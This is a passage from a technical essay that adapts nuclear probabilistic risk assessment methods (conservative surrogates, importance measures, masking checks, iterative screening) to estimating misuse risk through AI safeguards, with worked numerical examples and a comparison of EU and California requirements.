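AI developers can make the same kind of comparison with their own records. The ransomware model predicts that the classifier will stop 180 of 200 attempts a year. If the classifier stops 1,800 attempts a year that reviewers confirm as real, the number of attempts in the model is too low, and a cautious surrogate for account review may be hiding the error. The comparison leaves out the attacks that every safeguard missed.

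### Scenarios missing from the total

The total risk can still be too low when a surrogate is inflated, because the model may leave out other ways for harm to occur. An NRC review of real fires found events that fire models don't cover, such as several fires starting at once. Siu and colleagues mention a 2010 accident at the Robinson plant in South Carolina, where a second fire resulted from the accident rather than starting it. They could not estimate how much such events would add to the total.

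Finkel argued that caution in some parts of a calculation may compensate for omissions elsewhere. For example, assessments of contaminated water often counted the chemicals people drank but not those they inhaled in the shower. Engineers also add safety margins to cover failures that nobody has identified. But the size of a surrogate's margin depends on what the analyst knows about one safeguard, not on the size of the omissions.

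In the risk model with two separate routes, the estimated total was 60 successes and the true total was 12, a margin of 48. Suppose attackers can also reach the AI model through a partner company's app, which has neither safeguard, and make 100 attempts there each year. All 100 succeed, so the true total is 112, almost twice the estimate.

Replacing a surrogate with a measured value can then make the total less accurate. If the developer tests account review and finds that it misses only one attacker in fifty, the analyst uses that rate instead of the surrogate and the total falls to 12. The estimate for the interface is now accurate, but the total is less than a ninth of the true figure because it still omits the partner's app.

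Published AI risk models have limits of this kind. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues leaves out organised groups, and adding up the nine cyberattack models by Murray and colleagues would not give the total risk from misuse. Models that start from attackers' attempts also cannot include an event like the July 2026 incident in AISI's evaluation.

The analyst should therefore list the known omissions next to the total, and give a scenario its own entry when there is any basis for estimating how often it occurs. If the partner's safeguards are assumed to have no effect, the app would raise the model's total from 60 to 160. The 160 is an upper bound for the three routes together, as long as attackers make no more attempts than assumed.

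## Checking whether a surrogate hides the real weak point

An overestimate of total risk can still be safe to act on, but neither overestimates nor underestimates are safe for ranking weak points. If an analyst overstates the risk from one route, every other route looks less important than it is. Jackson and colleagues point out that research on catastrophic AI risk has few systematic ways to compare scenarios, which makes it hard to use for setting priorities. A risk model makes such comparisons possible, but a surrogate can distort them.

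Consider an AI system that attackers can reach by two routes. On route A they make 10 attempts a year, and each attempt has to get past a classifier and then account review. This time account review is the measured safeguard, with a miss rate of 30 percent, and nobody has measured the classifier. On route B attackers make 2 attempts a year against an access check that misses 5 percent. Each success causes one harm. If c is the classifier's miss rate, the expected number of harms a year is

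R = 10 × c × 0.3 + 2 × 0.05 = 3c + 0.1.

If an analyst gives the classifier zero credit by setting c to 1, the total is 3.1 harms a year, and route A supplies 97 percent of it. If the classifier really misses 1 percent of attacks, the total is 0.13, and route B supplies 77 percent. The real weak point is then the access check, which looks almost irrelevant in the zero-credit model.

### Three importance measures

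Importance measures compare the current calculated risk, R, with the risk if a safeguard always failed, R(1), and the risk if it never failed, R(0). In the zero-credit model, R is 3.1. For account review, R(0) is 0.1, because only route B's risk would remain. R(1) is 10.1, because all ten attempts on route A would succeed, adding 10 to route B's 0.1.

Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that involves the safeguard's failure:

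FV = (R − R(0)) / R = (3.1 − 0.1) / 3.1 = 97 percent.

Birnbaum importance is the sensitivity of the risk to the safeguard's failure probability:

B = R(1) − R(0) = 10.1 − 0.1 = 10 harms a year.

Each percentage point on account review's miss rate therefore adds 0.1 harms a year.

Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the safeguard always failed:

RAW = R(1) / R = 10.1 / 3.1 = 3.3.

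The last measure comes from *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), which recommends it for deciding which parts of a plant most need maintenance. For choosing improvements, it defines a companion measure, risk reduction worth, as R / R(0), which contains the same information as Fussell-Vesely importance. Rausand warns in *System Reliability Theory* that the literature does not always define importance measures consistently, and the NRC's glossary defines risk achievement worth as either a ratio or a difference. Comparing two risk studies therefore requires checking which version each one uses.

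The table gives all three measures for each safeguard, first with zero credit for the classifier and then with its true miss rate of 1 percent.

| Safeguard | FV, zero credit | FV, true rate | Birnbaum, zero credit | Birnbaum, true rate | RAW, zero credit | RAW, true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 97% | 23% | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 24 |
| Account review | 97% | 23% | 10 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
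| Access check | 3% | 77% | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 16 |

The Fussell-Vesely figures add up to more than 100 percent because every success on route A involves two safeguards failing and is counted in both safeguards' figures.

### How zero credit distorts the ranking

With zero credit, the classifier has a risk achievement worth of 1, the lowest possible value, because the analyst assumed that it always fails, which makes R and R(1) equal. Switching it off wouldn't change the modeled risk, but it would raise the actual number of harms from 0.13 to 3.1 a year, about 24-fold. Any safeguard with zero credit gets a value of 1 for the same reason, so nobody should use such a model to argue that the safeguard is dispensable.

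Birnbaum importance avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the safeguard's own failure probability. The classifier scores 3 in both columns. That is its maximum benefit. Its actual benefit is (1 − c) × 3 harms prevented a year, which could be as low as zero. A high Birnbaum importance for an unmeasured safeguard is a reason to test it, and perhaps to leave it running in the meantime.

The surrogate also makes the access check, which is on the other route, look less important, and account review, which is on the same route as the classifier, look more important. If the classifier stops nothing, account review is the only defence on route A, so its Birnbaum importance is 10. That falls to 0.1 if the classifier stops 99 attacks in 100, because few attacks then reach account review.

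Suppose the developer can afford to halve the misses of one measured safeguard:

| Improvement | Cut in risk, zero-credit model | Cut in risk, true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the misses of account review | 1.5 harms a year (48%) | 0.015 (12%) |
| Halve the misses of the access check | 0.05 (1.6%) | 0.05 (38%) |

A developer who follows the zero-credit model will improve account review and prevent 0.015 harms a year, when the same effort on the access check would have prevented more than three times as many. The 0.05 for the access check is correct in both columns, but its percentage changes because the surrogate inflates the total. An analyst should therefore report the absolute benefit of each improvement as well as the percentage. The comparison will still be wrong, since the 1.5 for account review is a hundred times too high, but readers won't dismiss the access check as worthless.

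### Where the ranking flips

The two routes contribute equally when 3c = 0.1, which gives c = 0.033. Above a miss rate of 3.3 percent, route A is the larger contributor, and below it route B is. More generally, the ranking flips where

c = (harms a year on the other route) / (harms a year on this route with zero credit).

| Classifier's miss rate | Total harms a year | Route A's share | Cut from halving route B's misses | Classifier's RAW |
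|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1 | 97% | 1.6% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 94% | 3% | 1.9 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 90% | 5% | 3.1 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 75% | 13% | 7.8 |
| 3.3% | 0.2 | 50% | 25% | 16 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 23% | 38% | 24 |

Replacing zero credit with a moderate surrogate doesn't solve the problem. The UK's nuclear regulator uses a miss rate of 30 percent as the cap for software claims without strong evidence. At that rate, the total falls by two thirds, but route A still supplies 90 percent of it. An analyst who checked only the total might think the model had become much more realistic, even though the ranking hadn't changed.

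Tests can show whether the classifier's miss rate is above or below 3.3 percent. If it misses nothing in 89 representative trials, the bound for runs without failures puts its miss rate below 3.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. This small number of trials is enough because the analyst needs only enough evidence to tell which route matters more, not a precise miss rate.

Even so, 89 trials is a minimum. A classifier whose true miss rate is 1 percent has only a 41 percent chance of getting through 89 trials without a miss, and one miss raises the requirement to about 140 trials. A test of about 230 trials that allows up to three misses would give the same assurance, and the same classifier would pass it about 80 percent of the time. A bound just below 3.3 percent also shows only that route B contributes at least as much risk as route A. To show that route B supplies three quarters of the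 risk, the testers would need a bound of 1 percent, which takes 299 trials without a miss.

The flip point also depends on the measured inputs. If the access check's true miss rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, the flip point could be anywhere from 2 to 5.3 percent. The number of clean trials needed ranges from 149 at 2 percent to 55 at 5.3 percent. An analyst who wants to be sure that route B matters more should plan for 149.

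This analysis assumes that the number of attempts on each route stays fixed. Attackers who can choose will compare their chances per attempt, which are 0.3c on route A and 0.05 on route B. These are equal when the classifier misses 17 percent. If it misses 10 percent, route A supplies most of the harm in the model, but an attacker has a better chance on route B. If all ten attackers on route A switch, route B produces 0.6 harms a year and route A none. For attackers who can choose, the access check is therefore the weak point at any miss rate below 17 percent, and 17 clean trials are enough to get below that.

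### Checks for masking in nuclear guidance

US nuclear plants have a practical reason to care about masking. Under a rule from 2004, an operator may relax special inspection and testing requirements for equipment that matters little to safety. A masked component could end up in that group by mistake. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote a guideline for sorting the equipment, which the NRC has endorsed. A component counts as potentially significant if it exceeds any one of three limits:

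- a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.005, added up over all the ways the component can fail;
- a risk achievement worth of 2 for the component failing alone;
- a risk achievement worth of 20 for a group of components failing together from a common cause.

The guideline's example is a valve with six entries in the risk model. Each entry has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.004 or less, which is below the limit, but their sum of 0.011 exceeds it. The valve's own risk achievement worth is 1.7, but the common-cause entry, for all three valves of its type failing together, has a value of 54, which exceeds the limit of 20.

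AI safeguards also need to be checked for common-cause failures. At the classifier's true miss rate, account review alone has a risk achievement worth of 1.5. If one new jailbreak defeated both the classifier and account review, every attempt on route A would succeed, and the risk would rise by a factor of 78. In the zero-credit model the factor is 3.3, so the surrogate also understates how much a shared failure could increase the risk.

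The guideline addresses masking when a conservatively biased flooding analysis dominates the results. The analyst computes the importance measures twice, once with the whole model and once without the dominant contributor. A component that exceeds a limit in either calculation counts as potentially significant.

If route A received 100 attempts a year instead of 10, giving the classifier zero credit would put the access check's Fussell-Vesely importance at 0.003 and its risk achievement worth at 1.06. Both are below the limits, although the access check would actually account for a quarter of the risk. Without route A, its figures are 1 and 20, well above both limits. In a model with a dozen routes, the calculation without route A would also rank the other eleven against each other, but it can't show whether any of them matters more than route A.

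Before clearing a component that stays below every limit, the analyst moves all the human error probabilities up to their 95th percentiles and then down to their 5th, and does the same for common-cause failures. Both directions are necessary because, in the example of the two routes, raising the classifier's miss rate reveals the importance of account review, while lowering it reveals the importance of the access check. For fires, the guideline adds a run with no credit for manual firefighting. That run is one test among several, not the basis for the ranking. If safety equipment still appears unimportant after all the runs, the analyst has to explain why, for example because the plant has plenty of backups.

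The limits are conventions. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman, calls the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary". It notes that some applications rated a component highly only if it exceeded both 0.005 on the first measure and 2 on the second, or exceeded either 0.1 on the first or 100 on the second. In the zero-credit model, the access check (0.03 and 1.6) is significant under the Nuclear Energy Institute's rule but not under this one. At the classifier's true miss rate, it is significant under both, so the surrogate matters more here than the choice of rule.

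The letter also warns that gaps in a model distort its importance measures, and recommends giving the final decision-makers the results of sensitivity analyses and alternative methods. AI developers should not copy the numerical limits, which are meant to identify the few important components among the hundreds or thousands in a plant model. In a model with three safeguards, nearly everything exceeds the 0.005 limit.

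### When the ranking holds

Changing a dominant input doesn't always change the conclusions. Lyons and Vasavada, in *Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Nuclear Power Plants*, tested this in 2018 on the NRC's models of three plants. In one test they lowered the probability that an earthquake would cut off a plant's outside power. Such a loss is generally a dominant contributor to earthquake risk. In another they assumed that operators never fail at certain manual actions. Many importance figures changed, because each is relative to the total, but which equipment counted as significant appeared to stay largely the same. Only items close to a limit seemed likely to change category.

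This is somewhat reassuring, but the first test was mild. The plants' calculated earthquake risk fell by at most 5 percent, whereas correcting the classifier's miss rate lowers the total by 96 percent. Lyons and Vasavada also sorted equipment into two categories, which is less sensitive than choosing what to fix first.

Their paper gives the formula for combining importance across different hazards, and it shows where masking comes from. A component's overall Fussell-Vesely importance is the average of its importance for each hazard, weighted by that hazard's share of the total risk. If the two routes are treated as hazards, the access check has an importance of 0 on route A and 1 on route B. The overall figure in the zero-credit model is

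(0 × 3 + 1 × 0.1) / 3.1 = 0.03.

The surrogate changed the weights but not the access check's importance on route B. An analyst who lists each safeguard's importance on each route before combining the values will see that the access check is the only thing stopping attackers on route B.

### Why buildings start at the high end

Earthquake analysts have to assign rough strengths to everything in a plant before they know what matters. For most equipment, they often choose a median capacity towards the low end of the representative range. EPRI's guidance makes an exception for buildings and other major structures, whose capacities start towards the high end so that these structures don't mask the equipment. If the building collapses in the model during a moderate earthquake, it makes little difference whether a pump inside would have survived.

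The AI counterpart of a building is anything that several safeguards depend on. Suppose tests have shown that the classifier misses 1 percent, and that both routes run through one login service. An attacker who takes over the service gets past every other safeguard. If the chance of this is g for each attempt, the total is

R = 12g + (1 − g) × 0.13.

| Surrogate for the login service | Total harms a year | Access check's FV | Login service's RAW |
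|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.1 | 1.32 | 7% | 9 |
| g = 0.001 | 0.14 | 70% | 85 |

With the pessimistic value, the login service has by far the highest Fussell-Vesely importance and the access check has almost none. The access check ranks first again when the optimistic value is used.

The optimistic value isn't conservative, since the second row understates the total by a factor of nine if the true figure is 0.1. The optimistic value could also hide a weak login service, because the service's Fussell-Vesely importance falls to 8 percent. The analyst can guard against this by using the other two measures. The service's risk achievement worth is 85, which means the total depends heavily on the service being as strong as the analyst assumed, and its Birnbaum importance is about 12 whichever value the analyst enters. EPRI mentions Fussell-Vesely and Birnbaum as typical measures for the ranking,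 but Birnbaum is the better choice for anything that starts with an optimistic value.

The high starting value is also provisional. After the first ranking, engineers calculate detailed fragility curves for the most important items, put them into the model and rank everything again, usually several times. Bhargava and Vasquez recommend that the analyst first consider roughly the top 50 contributors, make initial calculations for those that don't pass screening, rerun the model and then consider the top 100. Repeating the ranking matters because some items may show up as important only after the analyst has corrected whatever was masking them.

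Bhargava and Vasquez treat structures differently. They allow the analyst to start with capacities from the screening tables, which may be conservative, and use sensitivity analysis later to decide whether a structure needs its own calculation. The decision depends partly on how strong the building is compared with the equipment inside it. If the equipment would fail first, the building's exact strength hardly matters. But they agree that ranking accident sequences properly requires realistic values. Both approaches can work if the analyst does the rerun. If there is time for only one run, EPRI's starting point is better for finding weak points, and the conservative one is better for bounding the total.

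An AI risk analyst can keep two versions of the risk model. One uses conservative surrogates and gives the total to compare with a limit. The other uses best estimates for the same safeguards, and the analyst compares its ranking of weak points with the first version's. The developer can act with some confidence where the rankings agree. Any differences are probably due to the surrogates.

### Sweep the surrogate, watch the ranking, measure what flips it

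Two versions of the model test only two values of each surrogate, and the ranking of contributors may change at other values. A fuller check lowers each surrogate in steps from its conservative value to the lowest plausible one and records the ranking at each step. This takes little work once the model exists.

The sweep should cover every influential input that nobody has measured, even if it isn't labeled a surrogate. Hardy and colleagues used 31 evaluation reports to rank, by frequency, the weaknesses that NRC reviewers found in the earthquake studies of the 1990s. Surrogate elements ranked fourth. The most common weakness was the treatment of human actions and of failures that the earthquake didn't cause, including unsupported error rates that could obscure the main contributors. In an AI model, the number of attempts on each route is often as poorly supported as the failure probabilities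 and affects the ranking just as much. If route A received 1 attempt a year instead of 10, the ranking would flip at a classifier miss rate of 33 percent rather than 3.3 percent.

Varying one surrogate at a time can miss a change in which route ranks as riskier. Suppose nobody has measured the access check either, and the analyst gives both it and the classifier zero credit. Route A then contributes 3 harms a year and route B contributes 2. If the true miss rates are 1 percent for the classifier and 5 percent for the access check, route B actually contributes more harm than route A. If they are 10 percent and 5 percent, the zero-credit ranking was right. The ranking depends on the ratio of the two miss rates, so the analyst should also run the model with one surrogate high and the other low, and then the other way round.

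Some surrogates don't change which route ranks as riskier. If route B received 80 attempts a year, it would produce 4 harms, more than route A could produce even with a useless classifier. The developer could then start on the access check without testing the classifier. If route A instead received 1,000 attempts a year, the ranking would flip only if the classifier's miss rate were as low as 0.03 percent. Unless the classifier could plausibly be that good, route A is the weak point.

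Several surrogates may be able to flip the ranking, and the developer may not have time to test them all. Uncertainty importance, a measure in the NRC's glossary, can help to choose between them. It is a safeguard's Birnbaum importance multiplied by the standard deviation of its failure probability. If the analyst thinks the classifier's miss rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is 0.29 and the uncertainty importance is 0.87 harms a year. The access check has a standard deviation of 0.01 from its tests and an uncertainty importance of 0.02 harms a year, so the classifier is the one to test first.

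However, uncertainty importance measures the effect on the total, which may differ from the effect on the decision. With 1,000 attempts a year on route A, the classifier's uncertainty importance would be 87, by far the largest in the model, but testing it would probably not change the decision about which route to work on. A developer who wants to know what to fix should test the safeguard whose plausible range contains a flip point, even if another safeguard adds more uncertainty to the total.

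## Deciding whether to keep or refine a surrogate

An analyst who knows how much a surrogate adds to the total, and whether it changes the ranking of weak points, still has to decide whether replacing it is worth the effort. That depends on what the developer will use the risk model for. Testing account review properly, for example, might take months of work with planted accounts, and the result might not change any decision.

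### Four uses of a risk model

In their 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus that AI risk modelling will need several models. A model that tests whether a system has crossed a limit must give clear results near that limit, while one that compares mitigations must represent the routes to harm correctly. Using the same model for both can introduce systematic distortions. Testing against a limit may also call for an upper bound, while ranking mitigations may need less caution.

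Applied to surrogates, this suggests a different rule for each use:

| Use | Value for the surrogate | Keep the surrogate if |
|---|---|---|
| Testing against a risk limit | Conservative | The total is below the limit |
| Ranking mitigations | Best estimate, then the highest and lowest plausible values | The same mitigation comes first each time |
| Judging a change | Whichever plausible values make the change look worst | The change is still acceptable |
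| Tracking risk over time | The same value in every period | It still fits the safeguard and its attackers |

Jackson and colleagues think agreement between models may matter more than accuracy when the goal is to rank mitigations. Two models can give very different figures for annual damage and still both rank mitigation A above B, and B above C. Before using a rough estimate for ranking, the analyst still has to check that the order holds across each surrogate's plausible range.

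Judging a change is harder, because a high miss rate isn't always the cautious assumption. In the ransomware example, 20 attackers a year reach account review, which has a surrogate miss rate of 0.5 and a true one of 0.2. Suppose the developer considers dropping account review to save money. Using the surrogate, the estimated number of successes rises from 10 to 20, an increase of 10. The true number would rise from 4 to 20, an increase of 16. The high surrogate made account review look less useful than it was. To be cautious about removing a safeguard, the analyst should assume that it currently works well. For example, a miss rate of 0.05 would give an estimated increase of 19.

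If a change affects a different safeguard, the surrogate stays the same before and after. Loosening the classifier so that it misses 15 percent of attempts instead of 10 adds 5 successful attempts in the model but only 2 in reality, so a high surrogate value is cautious. Halving the 10 percent miss rate prevents 5 successful attempts in the model but only 2 in reality, so the same value exaggerates the benefit. An analyst should therefore use a high value to estimate the harm from changing another safeguard and a low value to estimate the benefit.

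When a developer tracks risk from year to year, replacing a surrogate with a measured value can make risk appear to fall when it has risen. Suppose the model gives 10 successes in the first year, using a surrogate for the share of attempts that account review misses. In the second year, attempts rise from 200 to 300 and tests show that the share is 0.2, so the model gives 300 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 6. The published total has fallen by 40 percent, but the true number has risen from 4 to 6. The analyst should recalculate the first year with the measured value and publish both first-year figures.

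### Pass/fail tests and risk profiles

Established industries already separate some of these uses. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine two kinds of safety analysis.

A deterministic analysis checks whether the system would survive each of a short list of severe accidents. Engineers make pessimistic assumptions, such as a slow operator or an extra equipment failure, and the result is yes or no. A probabilistic analysis covers as many accidents as possible, sometimes thousands, and estimates how often each would happen, without overstating or understating the risk. A conservative surrogate suits a deterministic analysis, but in a probabilistic one it is a temporary value that the analyst should replace if it significantly affects the results.

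Industries differ in how they combine fixed requirements with probabilities. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Banks mostly work with probabilities, but their regulators also require them to show that they could survive a fixed scenario such as a severe recession. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding, is the strictest of the three. It accepts only evidence that can be verified by observation, measurement or testing, so it doesn't use probabilistic risk assessment for certification. Engineers have used probabilities for a new technology, lithium-ion batteries, but only to guide the design.

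An AI developer could copy the airliner test by assuming that each safeguard fails completely, one at a time. Without account review, the ransomware model gives 20 successes a year. Without the classifier, and with account review at its surrogate of 0.5, it gives 100. A developer that had promised to stay below 25 after losing any one safeguard would fail the test, which would show that keeping the promise depends on the classifier.

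Touzet and colleagues go further and argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. Meeting that limit would require proof, which they say isn't possible for current AI systems, partly because nobody can list all the ways such a general technology might fail. A surrogate doesn't help here, because any value above zero exceeds the limit.

A developer needs a risk limit to test against, and should set it as a number before running the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. With a limit that vague, a developer can call almost any total acceptable after seeing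 it.

### When a conservative result is good enough

The clearest stopping rule comes from earthquake studies. In 1999 Kennedy, one of the two engineers behind the surrogate element, proposed a rough method for estimating a plant's core damage frequency from a margin assessment, which checks the plant's strength but doesn't calculate that frequency. Ravindra and Budnitz later tested whether analysts could make the estimate this way.

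The analyst starts with the plant's capacity from the margin assessment, or with the screening level if everything passed. The analyst then uses this capacity and a generic value for the spread, β, in the usual earthquake calculation to estimate the core damage frequency. If the result is below one case of core damage per million years, the analyst stops and treats the earthquake risk as low. If it is higher, the analyst needs a more realistic estimate.

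If everything in a plant passed the screening, the analyst calculates separate fragility curves for items that only just passed or that earlier studies found important. If some items failed, usually fewer than 20, the analyst calculates a curve for each of them. The analyst then works out which combinations of failures would damage the core, including human errors and breakdowns that the earthquake didn't cause.

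Ravindra and Budnitz tried the rough method on two plants. Nine Mile Point 2 had both a margin assessment and a full probabilistic study, so they could compare the two directly. The rough estimate there was conservative because it used conservative capacities. They add the condition that human errors and unrelated breakdowns must be unimportant for the equipment on which the margin assessment relies.

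Surry 1 in Virginia had only a full study, so they worked backwards to what a margin assessment would have found. A few important items turned out to be weaker than the screening level. The rough estimate was still reasonable, but it was not necessarily conservative, for three reasons:

- It left out the risk from everything stronger than the screening level.
- The generic β might be too high for the equipment, which would make the calculated risk too low.
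- It could miss accidents in which earthquake damage combines with an unrelated breakdown or a human error.

They did not expect the omitted equipment or the generic β to make a large difference. The missing combinations are a more basic problem, because a margin assessment doesn't include a systematic search for them.

All three mistakes are easy to make with AI safeguards. An analyst might model only the safeguards that did badly in tests and assume that the others never fail. They might take the spread of a fragility curve from another company's product. Or they might leave out the case where a jailbreak gets past the classifier while the account review software is down. In each case, the total risk estimate could be too low even if the surrogate is conservative.

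A pass is therefore acceptable only if the model is complete enough and the surrogate is conservative. For AI, completeness is the harder condition to meet. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A developer who compares a risk total from such a method with a limit should say which routes to harm the total covers and claim a pass only for those.

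Showing that a surrogate is conservative can also take most of the work that the surrogate was supposed to save. In comments published by Sandia National Laboratories on the industry's standard for earthquake studies, NRC staff point out that ensuring an estimate is conservative may require a more realistic estimate to compare it with. Zero credit needs no such comparison, which is a good reason to try it first when testing against a limit.

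An analyst learns much less about the risk from a failed test than from a passed one. Suppose the limit is 5 successes a year, and the model gives 20 with zero credit for account review, but the true figure is 4. The analyst should run the model again with the lowest plausible miss rate, here 0.1, before deciding what to do.

| Limit, successes a year | Total with a miss rate of 1 | Total with a miss rate of 0.1 | What to do |
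|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 2 | Keep the surrogate |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | Measure account review |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | Reduce the risk in some other way |

A test of account review can change the outcome only in the middle row. In the last row, even an excellent result would leave the total at twice the limit.

The middle row also shows how precise the test has to be. The total meets the limit of 5 if account review misses no more than a quarter of attackers. Passing a test with 30 planted accounts and at most three misses would show this with 95 percent confidence. If account review actually misses one attacker in ten, it would pass that test about 65 percent of the time. If it misses one in five, the developer would need roughly 220 planted accounts for an even chance of passing. When the true miss rate is that close to a quarter, adding another safeguard may take fewer resources than proving that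 the existing one is good enough.

### Refining the surrogates that matter

When a model has many surrogates, analysts need an order for working through them. Bhargava and Vasquez wanted to keep engineers from spending money on detailed calculations for items that turned out to hardly matter. The table lists the steps of their procedure, with an AI version of each.

| Step | Nuclear plant | AI risk model |
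|---|---|---|
| Start rough | Give each item a generic capacity, or one judged from existing calculations | Give each unmeasured safeguard a cautious value |
| Rank | List about 50 top contributors | List the safeguards behind the largest risks |
| Refine the leaders | Make simple calculations for items below the screening level | Run a short test of each leading safeguard |
| Rerun | Enter the results and list about 100 top contributors | Enter the results and rank again |
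| Repeat | Continue until the ranking stops changing | The same |
| Check the exclusions | Compare results with and without the strongest earthquakes | Put back any skilled attackers left out earlier |
| Finish | Make detailed calculations for the most significant items | Commission full red-team campaigns against the safeguards that still lead |

After checking the exclusions, the analyst may have to redo earlier steps. If the strongest earthquakes change the results, Bhargava and Vasquez raise the cut-off and may have to calculate a few more curves. Similarly, a safeguard that looks adequate against hobbyists may move up the ranking once the model includes criminal groups.

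Suppose a developer offers an AI model through five routes, each with one untested safeguard. The analyst assumes a miss rate of 0.5 for all five, then repeatedly tests whichever untested safeguard contributes most to the estimated risk. The measured miss rates are 0.05 for the programming interface, 0.2 for the chat window and one third for a partner company's app.

| Route | Attempts a year that reach the safeguard | Successes, all at 0.5 | After the first test | After the second | After the third |
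|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming interface | 60 | 30 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chat window | 20 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Partner's app | 18 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Phone app | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Batch service | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 104 | 52 | 25 | 19 | 16 |

The first two tests each change the ranking. The third doesn't, so the analyst can stop testing and keep the surrogates for the phone app and the batch service. The programming interface, which supplied more than half of the first total, ends up third. A developer who had acted on the first ranking would have strengthened a safeguard that was already good and neglected the partner's app.

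An unchanged ranking is weaker evidence if the untested values might be too low, because a safeguard that starts with an optimistic value may never rank high enough for anyone to test it. In this example, the analyst can rule out that problem for first place, because the phone app would let through 4 attackers even if its safeguard failed every time, still fewer than the partner's app. Similarly, the NRC staff comments require analysts to use the finished model to confirm that screened-out components don't become significant. For the more demanding of two grades of study, the staff expect realistic values, but accept conservative or generic ones if the analyst shows that these neither change the conclusions nor mask risk.

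Bhargava and Vasquez would accept a lower screening level in a plant whose total risk is high, since a small contributor matters less there. This makes sense for deciding where to work first, but it would be a poor reason never to refine a surrogate, because the surrogate's share of the total risk grows as the developer fixes the larger problems.

### When nobody can refine the surrogate

Sometimes a developer can't run the test that would resolve the question. A partner company may refuse to let anyone attack its filter, or the attackers of concern may be too skilled for testers to imitate. The developer then has to decide while still relying on the surrogate.

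The risk assessment should at least report a range. If account review might miss between 10% and all of the attackers who reach it, the total is between 2 and 20 successes a year, so the model can't be used to tell whether the system meets a limit of 5. A single figure from the middle would hide that uncertainty. The range doesn't settle the decision either, but it lets executives or regulators see that the risk they would be accepting may be four times the limit.

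Restricting access can bring the conservative total below the limit without learning more about the safeguard. Suppose the developer offers the risky abilities only to vetted customers, and attempts fall from 200 a year to 40. With zero credit for account review, the total is 40 × 0.1 × 1 = 4. The pass now depends on the estimate of 40 attempts, which needs its own evidence and has to include attackers who steal a vetted customer's account.

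The third option is to add a safeguard that testers can measure. If a second filter stops at least three quarters of the attackers who get past the classifier, the total falls to 5 or less, even with zero credit for account review. Testers could show this with 95 percent confidence if the filter stopped all of eleven independent attacks that had already beaten the classifier. A campaign in which the attacker adapts would count as only one attack. The filter should also block requests automatically, so that it doesn't add to the account reviewers' workload.

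If none of this reduces the risk enough, Stelling and colleagues argue that a company's policy should commit it to pausing development or deployment until it has sufficient controls. Most of the policies they read use phrases such as "may consider" for such steps. This vague wording leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time, who will probably be under pressure to release.

### The record a reviewer needs

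A reviewer can't judge a surrogate from its value alone. For the phone app in the five-route example, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Miss rate of 0.5, for criminal groups |
| Reason | An outside expert is certain that the safeguard stops at least half of them; nobody has tested it |
| Direction of error | Too high if the expert is right; too low if attackers share a working bypass |
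| Share of the total | 2 of 16 successes a year, or about 13 percent |
| Effect on the ranking | Fourth of five; level with the chat window if it always fails, but never first |
| Expiry date | Six months from now, or earlier if the safeguard changes or someone publishes a bypass |

The direction of error matters most to someone who wants to use the total for a new purpose, because a value that is cautious when checking against a risk limit can be incautious when evaluating a proposed change. Under EPRI's guidance, engineers should document all the assumptions behind their screening.

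Jackson and colleagues suggest tracking the evidence for each assumption in a risk model and the analyst's confidence in that assumption. The people who maintain the model can then see which assumptions new information undermines. This information could come from incident databases, threat intelligence and logs of how attackers use the AI system. Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a model, but generally thought that events such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack should trigger updates, as well as any fixed schedule. A schedule alone could update the model too slowly in busy periods and needlessly in quiet ones.

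A review date is still useful as a backstop, because people may not notice the event. If the date passes without a review, the value could revert to 1. That would raise the calculated risk and give the developer a reason to revisit the surrogate.

### What the EU and California require

The most detailed official requirements are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for such models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later.

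California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties fall on developers that build very large models and have annual revenues above $500 million. The comparison below uses the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Entry in the record | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
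|---|---|---|
| Value | An estimate of probability and severity, in numbers or words, for each major risk | A published summary of risk assessments and their results |
| Reason | A detailed justification for accepting the risk | A description of how the developer reviews whether its mitigations are adequate |
| Direction of error | A safety margin that allows for uncertainty about safeguards | Not required |
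| Share of the total | Not required | Not required |
| Effect on the ranking | Not required | Not required |
| Expiry date | Conditions under which the justification would fail, and updates when it is undermined | A yearly review of the safety framework, and any criteria that trigger updates |

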